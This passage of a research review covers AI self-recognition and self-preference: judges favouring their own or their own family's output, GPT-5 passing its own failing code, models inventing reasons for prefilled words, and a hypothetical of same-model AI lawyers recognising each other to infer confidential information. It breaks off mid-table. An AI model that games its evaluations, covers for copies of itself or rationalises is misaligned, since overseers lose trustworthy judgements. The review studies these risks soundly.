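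Other researchers found that they could tell who wrote a text from a model's internal activity, even when the model's answers were unreliable. In *Cognitive Surgery* (2025), Zhou, Zhu and colleagues showed three 8-billion-parameter models one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. The models' average accuracy was between 39% and 49%, no better than chance. The team then trained a classifier on last-layer activity, using texts whose authors they knew, and edited that activity so that the model gave the classifier's answer. Accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen, 66% for Llama and 88% for a DeepSeek model. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) likewise reports that a linear classifier could separate a model's summaries from people's, even when the summaries were very short.

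These classifiers learned from labelled examples, which a model doesn't have when it reads a message. Qwen's activity could also be used to tell human text from ChatGPT's, though Qwen wrote neither. Its activity evidently reflects many differences in style, but this doesn't mean that Qwen recognises any style as its own.

### One model in many characters

Larger models may be better at recognising their own text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) placed one-sentence news summaries in the user message and asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written them. The model gave "Me" a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for people's. It also denied writing famous passages it had memorised, despite very low output entropy on them. G. and Lindsey treat low entropy on a model's own text as an implicit form of recognition, but it therefore can't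 fully explain the model's answers.

G. then had the model write summaries as 22 different characters, using system prompts such as "You are a pirate". When the model judged the summaries without such a prompt, it labelled the librarian's as its own with probability 0.89 and the pirate's with probability 0.05, although it had written both. When it also judged in character, it labelled that character's summaries as its own with an average probability of 0.78. As the pirate, it labelled the dragon's summaries as its own 97% of the time, but as the dragon, it labelled the pirate's as its own only 30% of the time.

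For the most distinctive characters, the best predictor of whether the model claimed a text as its own was how much lower its output entropy on the text was in character than as the ordinary Assistant. G. also tried each of the other characters as the point of comparison, and none worked as consistently. He suggests that the model in effect compares how likely its current character and the ordinary Assistant are to have written the text. This is a conjecture from correlations in one model, with about 30 summaries per character.

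### What the model was about to say

When a language model processes text that comes after its own turn, it has access to both the words of that turn and the internal activity that led up to them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models use that activity to tell their own words from a prefill.

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say that, it typically called the word an accident. He then repeated the test, this time adding the model's internal representation of "bread" to its activity on the original sentence, before the prefill. The model now often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

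To control for the disturbance itself, the experiment also added the representation of a different word. Adding the matching representation only after the prefill did not have the same effect. The model therefore seems to check what it had been about to say. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other Claude models, and Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable.

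This evidence concerns the model's own earlier turn. The method it suggests, in which the model checks its earlier intention, would not work on a message from another instance. The recipient gets only the words, not the activity that produced them, so it has no earlier intention of its own to check.

### Preference for an assigned identity

The swapped labels in the summary experiments suggested that a name alone can create a preference. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) studied this without showing models any of their own text, by asking them to match positive and negative words with the names of AI systems. On its public website, GPT-4o favoured "GPT" over "Gemini" on 98% of the words. Through the programming interface, where the model isn't told what it is, the figure was 53%.

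The researchers then wrote an identity into the system prompt. When the prompt said that GPT-4o was ChatGPT, it favoured GPT over Gemini on 94% of the words. When the prompt said that it was Gemini, it favoured GPT on only 0.2%. Gemini 2.0 Flash also favoured the name it was given, except when told it was ChatGPT, when it showed no clear preference between GPT and Gemini. The effect even appeared with "Kingo", an AI system the researchers had made up.

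The preference for the assigned identity carried over to more practical judgements, though the differences were often small. In one test, GPT-4o used a seven-point scale to rate a job candidate who had praised ChatGPT or one who had praised Gemini. When assigned the identity of ChatGPT, it gave them 5.17 and 4.98 respectively. When assigned the identity of Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. In 20 of 24 comparisons of candidates, security software and medical chatbots, the option linked to the assigned identity scored significantly higher. Lehr and colleagues argue that this is more than role play, because telling the models to be neutral barely changed the results. This is weak evidence, since a model can play the part of Gemini and still treat its ratings as neutral.

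Training can also change which text a model identifies as its own. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, to identify Qwen's text as its own. When the trained model judged answers, it ranked Qwen's 1.14 places higher on average. Training Qwen to identify a larger GPT-OSS model's text as its own had a similar but smaller effect of 0.33 places. The shifts were largest when the training task resembled the judging task, so the models may partly have learned to pick a certain style regardless of the question.

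Labels do not always matter this much. Chae and colleagues found that labels could shift a judge's scores, but the stated author made little difference in the code reviews that Khullar and colleagues studied. A name may count for more when the reader has little else to judge by. This could happen with news summaries, since several can be equally good, whereas a patch either works or fails.

### Recognition between instances

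Davidson and colleagues give an example of why recognition between copies could matter. Two parties to a legal dispute each hire an AI lawyer, and both lawyers run on the same model. If one lawyer notices this, it could simulate the other's next moves or try to work out what the other's client has said in confidence.

To trust its own text more without being told who wrote it, a model would have to recognise a single text in a user or tool turn, with no second text for comparison and nobody asking about authorship. In the closest test, St. Amand and colleagues put single texts in user turns, and 19 of 23 models did better than chance at telling their own texts from those of an equally able model. But the prompt asked the models about authorship and told them that half the texts were their own. An agent reading its messages would have to consider who wrote them without being asked, and then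 let the answer affect what it does. A label such as "from another copy of you" would remove the need for recognition, but it would be just as effective if an impostor used it.

A model that claims any text it thinks is good may appear to recognise its own writing, but it will also claim other strong writers' arguments, so a copy will have no advantage over another equally capable writer. A copy with something unusual in its context may also write in a way that the reader doesn't recognise, just as the ordinary Assistant almost always denied writing the pirate's summaries.

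## Why a model's own text is easy for it to read

A model judging text could favour its own writing without recognising it. According to the familiarity account, a model gives higher scores to text it finds predictable, and its own text is predictable to it because the same weights produced it. It would score another model's text just as highly if that text were equally predictable. If this is right, a model favours messages from other instances of itself even when nothing identifies the sender, and favours messages from closely related models almost as much.

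### Predictable text and higher scores

Two papers from 2024 linked predictability to the scores model judges give before anyone used it to explain self-preference. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* compared model judges with people on grammar correction and turning data into text. GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 model overrated sentences they found likely and underrated unlikely ones. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, GPT-4 favoured low-perplexity summaries more strongly than expert annotators did. It also tended to rate summaries lower when the source article had high perplexity, which did not affect the experts' ratings.

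Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that the same tendency explains why judges favour their own output. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to a question. Eight models judged pairs that included one of their own answers, without being told so. The team showed each pair in both orders and measured bias as a difference between two rates of agreement:

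bias = P(judge agrees with the person | the person preferred the judge's answer) − P(judge agrees with the person | the person preferred the other answer)

GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs (about 94%) where they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of the 278 (about 42%) where they preferred the other one. Its bias is the difference between these rates, 0.52. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, two early open models, also had a substantial bias, while the other five models' bias was close to zero.

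This measure treats each human vote as correct. People preferred GPT-4's answer in seven out of eight pairs, and some of the votes against it were probably careless. A judge that always chose the better answer would disagree with those votes, so they may account for part of the 0.52.

Wataoka and colleagues tested the familiarity account on six of the eight judges, the only ones whose token probabilities they could get. They measured how much the two answers in each pair differed in perplexity, which is lower for text the judge finds more predictable. They then grouped the pairs by that difference and counted how often judges and people chose each answer. Four of the six judges favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. When the team separated pairs that contained the judge's own answer from pairs that did not, those four judges chose their own answers about as often as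 other models' answers at the same difference in perplexity. All of the judges also found their own answers more predictable on average, so a preference for predictable text would be enough to produce self-preference.

The results only partly fit this account. Two of the four judges that favoured predictable text, Vicuna-7b and a model from the Open Assistant project, found their own answers more predictable but showed little self-preference. GPT-4, which had the largest bias, was one of the two models whose probabilities were unavailable. Later Llama models also favoured predictable text more than people did, but the team could not measure their self-preference because the dataset had no human votes on those models' answers.

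Wataoka and colleagues illustrate GPT-4's bias with a user's request for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began its answer with a disclaimer that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The person preferred GPT-3.5's answer, and GPT-4 preferred its own. The team suggests that an advanced model may reward answers that follow the policies it learned in training. This competes with the familiarity account, because a model trained to add disclaimers will write them readily and rate them highly. Its text would then be predictable and score well, but the predictability wouldn't have caused the high score.

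Wataoka and colleagues suggest reducing the bias by combining several judges and giving less weight to any judge that finds a text especially predictable, but they did not test this. *Likelihood-based Mitigation* tested a correction that reduced the bias and often brought the judges' scores closer to people's.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Perplexity Trap* (2025) estimated the causal effect of perplexity on search systems that use language models to score how relevant a document is to a query. Lower perplexity raised the scores in most cases. The effect was usually statistically significant but weak. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judges that compare answers in different languages. It found a correlation of −0.3 to −0.4 between the difference in perplexity and the judge's preference, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, a judge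 was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for the account. It studied four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges compared answers to 194 prompts from every pair of families, in both orders, and never saw answers they had written. Like the other judging experiments, this setup is closest to reading a message from another instance.

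A judge's support for its own family, measured against its support for other families, mostly reflected how good the family's answers were (r = 0.95), so the researchers compared how different judges scored the same family's answers. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers a score of 0.497, where 0.5 is an even record, while the other three judges gave the same answers only 0.421 on average. All four families scored higher with their own judge than with the others, by the 3.4 to 8.4 points that Żatuchin cites.

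Judges predicted text from their own model family much more easily. Over the first 400 characters of an answer, the average log-probability per token was −0.69 for the judge's own family and −1.38 for others, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. In a regression with controls for quality, style and length, belonging to the judge's family raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35%. Also controlling for predictability reduced this to about 12%. This was a 61% drop in the regression coefficient for family, which was still statistically significant. Adding human verdicts on a subset of the pairs to the regression did not shrink the family effect.

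Awuni and colleagues warn that the 61% is not the share of the bias that predictability causes. Adding a variable to this type of regression can change the coefficients for technical reasons, and some other property of the text might make it both more predictable and better liked. They say a direct test would vary predictability while keeping quality fixed, which none of the judging studies here did.

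*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tests this account by checking whether the bias remains when perplexity is similar. The researchers measured how often a judge wrongly passed an answer that failed a requirement. They divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. They also sorted the texts each judge read into four groups by perplexity. In the most predictable quarter, the ratio was 1.48 on programming problems, 1.03 on medical questions and 0.94 on following instructions, where the interval included 1.

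The programming result suggests that predictability is not the whole explanation. But a quarter of all the texts is a broad group, so the judge's own programs may still have been the most predictable in it. The other three groups contained too few of the judges' own texts for a reliable comparison. The analysis also covered only open models, so it left out GPT-5, which had by far the strongest bias on the programming problems. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs failed, compared with about 2% for programs from unrelated models.

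The same researchers asked each judge whether it had written each text. On programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own programs that it said it had written and 0.72 for those it said it had not. They interpret this as support for the idea that recognition drives self-preference. However, models tend to claim text they rate highly, and a judge that rates a program highly will probably both claim it and pass it.

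*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* argues against familiarity more broadly. Ten models each repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then judged the selections. Each model chose consistently enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. The researchers argue that the lack of self-preference after controls therefore counts against familiarity. So does the effect of labelling a selection as the judge's own instead of another model's, which made a difference of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

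Familiarity can't explain why labels change how models judge identical text. But the absence of self-preference is only weak evidence against familiarity as a cause of self-preference, because the researchers did not measure perplexity. The judges read sentences from the fixed list in shuffled order, and a model may not find the sentences it habitually picks especially predictable when it reads them.

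### Confidence while reading

A model is the best predictor of its own output simply because it sampled that output, and the familiarity account requires little more than this. G. and Lindsey also found that a chat model is more confident about each next token, as measured by output entropy, when it reads its own text than when it reads other models' text. Sampling does not guarantee this second effect.

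In the comparison described earlier, only Llama read the answers. G. and Lindsey extended it by having Llama and the four other chat models (Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B) each read all five sets of answers in the assistant turn. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If the cause were just that one model wrote the blandest prose, we would expect all five to have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

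According to the paper's abstract, entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text (on-policy) than on other text (off-policy) across model families and sizes. The gap depends heavily on which texts are compared. Llama's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text, but these texts differ in genre and formatting as well as authorship. When models read answers to the same questions, the gaps were much smaller.

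G. and Lindsey repeated the comparison with models of four sizes. At around 2 billion parameters, models were no more confident on their own text than on other models' text, and sometimes slightly less. The gap in entropy grew with model size and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion parameters. A drop of 0.1 nats is like choosing among 10% fewer equally likely tokens, and a drop of 0.4 nats is like choosing among a third fewer.

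The effect also depends on training, and base models do not show it. The base version of Llama was no more confident on the chat version's answers than on other models' answers, and the OLMo-3 base model showed no gap on its own text. After the supervised fine-tuning and preference training described earlier, a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened OLMo-3's gap in all three formats, most strongly outside the assistant turn.

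The user turn is the most relevant format for messages between instances, and Llama kept some of its extra confidence there. The matrix of five models covers only the assistant turn, so the evidence for user turns comes from Llama, the comparison by size and the OLMo-3 checkpoints. If other developers' reinforcement learning works as it did in OLMo-3, newer models may show the effect more strongly in user turns. That extrapolates from a single family of models, and G. and Lindsey note that all the models they compared are well behind the frontier.

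The instances in a real system may also have different instructions. When G. and Lindsey gave all five models the same persona, either a pirate or a scientist, each was still most confident on its own text. But when Llama wrote under one persona and read under another, its entropy was higher than when the personas matched. So a copy with a different system prompt would probably lose part of the advantage.

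### The role of input surprise

G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to how a model reacts to each token it reads. They gave Llama a fixed context, appended one token, and measured how the entropy of its next prediction changed. By repeating this with more and less likely tokens, they found a roughly linear relationship:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

H is the entropy before the new token, H′ is the entropy after it, and S is the token's surprise. The average surprise of a token sampled at temperature 1 equals H, so (S − H)/H measures how much more surprising the token was than expected, as a fraction of H. The number a is the strength of the reaction, and β is the change in entropy when S equals H.

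The value of a was similar for the chat model in a conversation, the chat model on web text, and the base model on web text. But β was close to zero on web text and strongly negative in conversation. Suppose H is 1 nat, a is 0.3, and β is 0 on web text and −0.2 in conversation (all invented values). After a token with a surprise of 1 nat, entropy stays at 1 nat on web text and falls to 0.8 in conversation. After a token with a surprise of 2 nats, it rises to 1.3 on web text and 1.1 in conversation.

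Low-temperature sampling may explain why a model is more confident on its own text. At a low temperature, the model mostly chooses likely tokens, so its text contains fewer unexpected tokens than its own probabilities predict. Each likely token lowers entropy a little, which makes the next one easier to predict. Even the base model's entropy fell as it wrote at low temperatures, while it stayed about level at temperature 1. Another writer's text contains more unexpected words, and each of them raises entropy again.

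To test whether surprise causes the change, G. and Lindsey looked for patterns in the network's activity that track how surprising the latest token was. Output entropy rose when they shifted the activity towards the high-surprise pattern and fell when they shifted it towards the low-surprise pattern. They also found a pattern that tracks output entropy itself, but shifting the activity along it across a range of 0.93 nats moved entropy by only about 0.05. So the network's confidence does not seem to depend on its internal representation of that confidence.

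G. and Lindsey don't know how the representation of surprise changes the model's predictions, or how much of the self-recognition effect it explains. They suspect that models also use stylistic clues and, in their own replies, compare the text with what they had planned to write.

### Reports of a prefill

G. and Lindsey also tested whether models can report that someone else wrote the beginning of their answer, known as a prefill. They told Llama-3.1-70B that there was a 50% chance of a prefill, then asked it to answer a question and judge whether there had been one. On five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, Llama assigned a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99 to a prefill.

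The researchers then changed what Llama had stored about the question. As a model reads, it keeps a record of its internal activity on earlier tokens and uses it when writing later ones. For a vague request such as "Think of a food" with a prefill about haggis, the researchers replaced the record of the request with one from a request to describe haggis, leaving the answer unchanged. The probability that Llama reported a prefill fell below 0.01 in four of the five topics and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements. When Llama had chosen its own topic, swapping in the record of a request about something else could make it report a prefill that had never happened, in all eight topics tested.

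The swap worked even when it was made only after Llama had finished its answer, just before the verdict. Llama therefore seems to compare the answer with the topic it had planned only when it has to give a verdict. The part of the swap that lay along the patterns for entropy and surprise had no effect on the verdict, and the rest reproduced the whole effect. So saying "I didn't write this" and becoming less confident while reading appear to depend on different mechanisms.

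This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about perplexity. Ackerman and Panickssery found that it was a poor predictor of whether a small Llama model claimed to have written a text, while Wataoka and colleagues found that it tracked judges' preferences well. A model may be confident about a text without claiming to have written it, as the larger Llama model was with famous passages.

Checking text against an earlier plan works only in the model's own turn, as in Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread". Reacting to surprise requires only the words and the reader's predictions, so it can also work in a user turn or a tool result.

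### Confidence and agreement

A model can confidently predict a text without believing it. For example, a model that has read many conspiracy theories may confidently predict how one ends and still say, when asked, that it is false. G. and Lindsey did not ask models whether the texts were true or whether the models would follow advice in them, and the study's everyday questions left little room for persuasion.

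People tend to find statements truer when they are easy to process, and it would be natural to expect something similar in language models. The closest evidence here comes from judges, which gave predictable text somewhat better scores. But a judge that chooses between two harmless answers has to prefer one of them, and it does not have to act on either. An agent that receives a plan from a colleague can refuse it. (Developers also find that models learn easily from low-perplexity text, but training changes the weights, whereas a message changes only the context.)

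Experiments on agents would also have to handle contexts that mix the agent's own words with files, search results and tool outputs it did not write. G. and Lindsey do not know what happens to the effect when the agent's own text and outside text alternate so often.

An unfamiliar message may become easier for a model to predict as it reads more of it. G. measured the ordinary Assistant version of Llama's surprise per token on text that the same model had written in character, such as a pirate's. The surprise started well above normal and declined as the model read further and adjusted to the voice. The same might happen with a long message from an instance with unusual instructions. However, we expect a model to adapt to any consistent writer, so this would not give a copy an advantage over a stranger.

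## How familiarity makes claims seem true to people

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy it feels to take something in. A sentence can feel easy because it is clearly written, because the print stands out from the page, or because the reader saw it last week. People tend to treat that ease as a sign that the sentence is true. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes this as a learned habit that forms because ease and truth often go together in everyday life. The habit misleads people when the ease comes from something unrelated to whether the sentence is true.

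If language models treated predictable text the way people treat familiar claims, a message from another copy of the same model would seem true partly because it was easy to predict. The human findings suggest several ways to test this, but only a few of these tests exist.

### Repetition and legibility

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had participants rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false, in three sessions two weeks apart. The statements covered subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, and were plausible but unlikely to be familiar to college students. One of the false ones, according to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, was that divorce is found only in technically advanced societies. Some statements appeared in every session and others did not. Ratings rose for the repeated statements,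 whether true or false, and stayed the same for the rest. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect.

Legible text, like repetition, can make a statement easier to process. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the less legible statements true at the rate expected by chance and the more legible ones true more often. They hadn't seen the statements before, so repetition can't explain the difference. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

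The effect of repetition is larger. Dechêne and colleagues (2010) combined 51 studies and estimated it at 0.39 to 0.53 standard deviations, depending on the method. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for this. If ratings are normally distributed, people would rate a typical repeated statement as truer than about 64% of new ones.

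Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. The more often people saw a statement, the truer it seemed to them.

Some researchers doubt that fluency is the whole explanation. Ye and colleagues also describe a referential theory, in which repetition strengthens the links between the concepts in a statement, and people judge the statement's truth by how coherent those links are. The two theories are compatible, and both predict that a reworded statement with the same meaning should also seem truer. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference in effect between repeating a statement's exact words and repeating its gist.

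### What weakens the effect

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that repetition made statements seem truer even when they contradicted what people already knew. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* extends this finding to a contested political subject. Researchers disagree somewhat about very implausible claims. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (2026), Bowes and Fazio say that repetition makes even highly implausible statements seem truer, while Ye and colleagues say that the effect is unreliable for extremely implausible ones.

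Asking people to judge whether a statement is true when they first see it nearly removes the effect. In the meta-analysis, the effect was 0.10 when people judged truth at first exposure, with an interval that included zero. It was 0.42 when they did an unrelated task instead, such as rating how interesting the statement was, and 0.47 when they only read or heard it. One explanation is that judging truth makes people recall what they know, so they rely less on how easy the statement feels to process. The protection seems to fade after about two days.

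General warnings that some statements may be false made no significant difference, but specific cues did. When people had reason to think a particular statement was false, repetition on average made it seem less true than a new one. This reversal was strong (−0.73) when the cue concerned the source, for example when every statement in a certain voice was false. Labelling a statement as false had no reliable effect. These last comparisons are tentative because they rest on 16 and 5 estimates.

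People can also learn to associate easy processing with falsehood. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (2015), this was harder to teach participants when the ease came from repetition than when it came from legible text.

### Rejecting one's own argument

People should find their own arguments easy to process, especially a few minutes after writing them. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested how people respond to such an argument when they believe somebody else wrote it.

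In the first experiment, 237 people solved five logic problems by choosing one of five answers and explaining their choice. They then saw each problem again with an answer and an explanation that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their own answer. For one problem, the researchers presented each person's own answer and explanation as the other participant's, and told the person that he or she had given a different answer.

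Afterwards, 53% of the participants said they had noticed the switch, although only a third of those could identify the problem. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. People who had argued for a wrong answer rejected their argument more often (66%) than people who had argued for the correct one (41%). In a second experiment with 174 people, the corresponding figures were similar, at 58%, 69% and 43%.

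The second experiment also checked how critical people were while writing. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer and then had to justify it. When they justified it, 17% of those with a wrong answer changed it, as did 13% of those with the right one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The same people became much better at telling good arguments from bad when they thought the arguments were someone else's.

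These participants rejected wording they had written only minutes earlier when they thought someone else had written it. Fluency can't explain this, because it should have made them more likely to accept the wording.

But they also thought they had given a different answer, so the supposed stranger seemed to be disagreeing with them. Trouche and colleagues argue that people examine an argument more carefully when they disagree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a follow-up where people read equally strong arguments from sources they either trusted or distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect how they evaluated the arguments. Disagreement may therefore have mattered more than the stranger's supposed authorship. The 56% also leaves out everyone who reported noticing the switch, and people who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to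 notice.

### Repetition effects in language models

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, ran the same illusory truth experiment on 1,000 people and on 1,000 participants simulated with a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since deprecated. They wrote 100 new statements. Each participant rated 32 of them for truth, interest, sentiment or importance on a six-point scale, then rated a second set of 32, half of them repeated from the first set. GPT-3 had no memory between prompts, so the second prompt included its first ratings.

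The team described the change in a statement's average rating with a line:

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

Here r is the rating of a new statement, and r′ is its rating after an earlier exposure. The offset is the gain for a statement rated at the middle of the scale, and the tilt is how much the gain changes with the original rating. For truth ratings, the offset was 0.26 for people and 0.54 for GPT-3, and the tilt was negative for both. With GPT-3's tilt of −0.18, a statement it had rated 5.5 would gain 0.18 points, while one it had rated 1.5 would gain 0.90. Repetition therefore raised ratings most for claims that GPT-3 had rated as false, though a low rating also has more room to rise.

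Exposure had no clear effect on average ratings of interest, sentiment or importance, for people or for GPT-3. It also had no effect on truth ratings if the first rating had already been about truth. This looks like the way accuracy prompts protect people from the effect of repetition, but GPT-3 could see its earlier truth rating in the second prompt and may have just repeated it.

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, knew of only one earlier direct test of the effect in language models, the study by Griffin and colleagues. They tested four newer models on the same 100 statements, presented as social media posts. Each model played a user who scrolled through five feeds of four posts and could comment on a post, share it or ignore it. One statement appeared in every feed. In the same context, the model then rated that statement and three new ones on a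 seven-point scale. The table shows how much higher the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. They attribute Qwen's pattern to mere exposure, the tendency to rate familiar things more highly. The two models differ in degree, since Gemma's other ratings also rose, unlike those of people and GPT-3 in the earlier study. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly.

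The models in this experiment also responded to the posts before rating them. A model that had shared a claim several times may have called it true to stay consistent, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of repetition. Ratings also depended on the other posts in the feed. Differences between feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, as much as differences between statements. All four models are small, so the results may not apply to the models that companies use as agents.

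Studies of related effects are similarly mixed. Bouleimen and colleagues cite 2024 work in which GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 withstood repeated false information while Llama-2-13b quickly became less accurate. They also cite a 2025 finding that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion, but a discussion contains new arguments as well as repetition. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of cognitive biases, draws a parallel with training data, where a model can become confident in a false claim that is repeated often, but that effect comes from training, not from reading a message.

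### Fluency compared with perplexity

In both experiments on models, the researchers supplied the statements, so the results cover repeated outside text and none of the four positions for same-model text. Whether the results apply to copies of the same model depends on how closely a model's perplexity resembles human fluency.

People feel fluency and then interpret it, so they can learn to take it as a sign of falsehood. Researchers calculate perplexity from a model's probabilities, and the model may not use anything like it when judging whether a claim is true. G. and Lindsey showed that Llama's internal representation of surprise affects its confidence about the next token, but they did not test whether it affects what the model judges to be true.

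The two also have different causes. In most experiments on people, a statement is easy to process because they have seen it before. A model can easily predict a copy's message on first reading because the author and the reader have the same weights. Repetition within a context can also make text more predictable, but neither Griffin and colleagues nor Bouleimen and colleagues measured perplexity. The closest human equivalent of reading a copy's message is reading a new claim worded as the reader might have worded it. Reber and Schwarz's experiment, which made unfamiliar statements easier to read, is therefore a better guide than Hasher and colleagues'. The effect Reber and Schwarz found was about a third as large as the one Ye and colleagues estimate for repetition.

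Each human finding still suggests a prediction for models.

| Finding in people | Prediction for models | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated claims seem truer | A claim seems truer after it has appeared in the context | Clear in GPT-3, Gemma and Qwen, slight in Llama, absent in GPT-5-nano |
| More repetitions add more belief | Belief rises with the number of times a claim appears | No known test; Bouleimen and colleagues always used five |
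| Legible claims seem truer | Rewording a claim to make it more predictable makes it seem truer | *Perplexity Trap* found a weak effect on relevance scores; no known test for truth |
| Knowledge does not protect | Repetition also helps claims that the model knows to be false | Low-rated claims gained most in GPT-3, but nobody checked what it knew |
| Judging truth at first sight weakens the effect | Asking a model to assess each message on arrival protects it | No boost in GPT-3, which could see its earlier rating |
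| An unreliable source reverses the effect | Repetition by a discredited sender lowers belief | No known test |
| People criticise their own argument more when it seems to be a stranger's | A model judges its own work more strictly outside its own turn | True of code patches in Khullar and colleagues' experiments, where changing only the stated author made little difference |

A test of the second prediction that uses several copies of the model would have to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of group pressure, because when many senders make the same claim, they also signal that they agree.

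When a copy's message contradicts the reader's own plan, fluency and apparent authorship should have opposite effects. The message would be easy to read, which should make it more convincing, but it would also appear to come from someone who disagrees, which leads people to scrutinize a message more closely. Trouche and colleagues showed participants their own arguments as if someone else had written them. Slightly more than half of those who did not notice rejected the argument.

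## How models treat mistakes in their own earlier output

People in Trouche and colleagues' experiments were more critical of their own arguments when they thought someone else had made them. Many language models similarly leave an error uncorrected in their own reply but correct the same error when a user makes it. They also rate their own bad code more generously in the conversation where they wrote it than in a new one. Most of this evidence is about text in a model's own current or earlier turns. A message from another instance appears in a different position in the conversation, and models in the same experiments were mostly more critical of text in that position.

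### Asking a model to check its own work

In self-correction, a model usually answers, receives feedback and then revises its answer. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that self-correction helps in general tasks when the feedback comes from the model itself. Several apparent successes depended on unfair comparisons. Some systems used the correct answer to guide the revision, though it would not be available in practice. Others started from an answer written under a weak prompt, which left plenty of room for improvement.

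Self-correction worked when models had reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code, or after large-scale fine-tuning. It also worked in a few tasks where the model could check each part of its answer separately. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that feedback is the bottleneck. *The Self-Correction Illusion*, a 2026 paper on how role labels affect whether models flag errors, describes a similar earlier result, in which models could fix an error when shown where it was but could not find it themselves.

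A model that fails to find its own error may lack the knowledge needed to find it, or may have that knowledge and not use it. Most early studies could not separate these cases.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares how a model responds to the same mistake in its own reply and in the user's message. In one version, Tsui prefills the model's reply with a wrong answer and the model continues from there. In the other, the wrong answer is in the user's message and the model starts a new reply. In Tsui's illustration, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. The model ends its turn without correcting the 3 in its own reply, but when the 3 is in the user's message, it says this is wrong and gives the answer as 2.

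A model that corrects the user evidently knows enough to correct itself. The self-correction blind spot is the share of this ability that disappears when the error is in the model's own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

Accuracy here is the fraction of items on which the model still reaches the right answer. A blind spot of 0 means the position of the error makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own turn.

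Tsui tested 14 open models, none in a long-reasoning mode, on three sets of errors. The first has trivial questions with answers that are off by one or the wrong way round. The second has solutions to school mathematics problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a reasoning error. The third and hardest has mathematics solutions with mistakes that language models made on their own. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models and the blind spot calculated from those averages.

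| Errors | Items | In the user's turn | In the model's turn | Blind spot | In the model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
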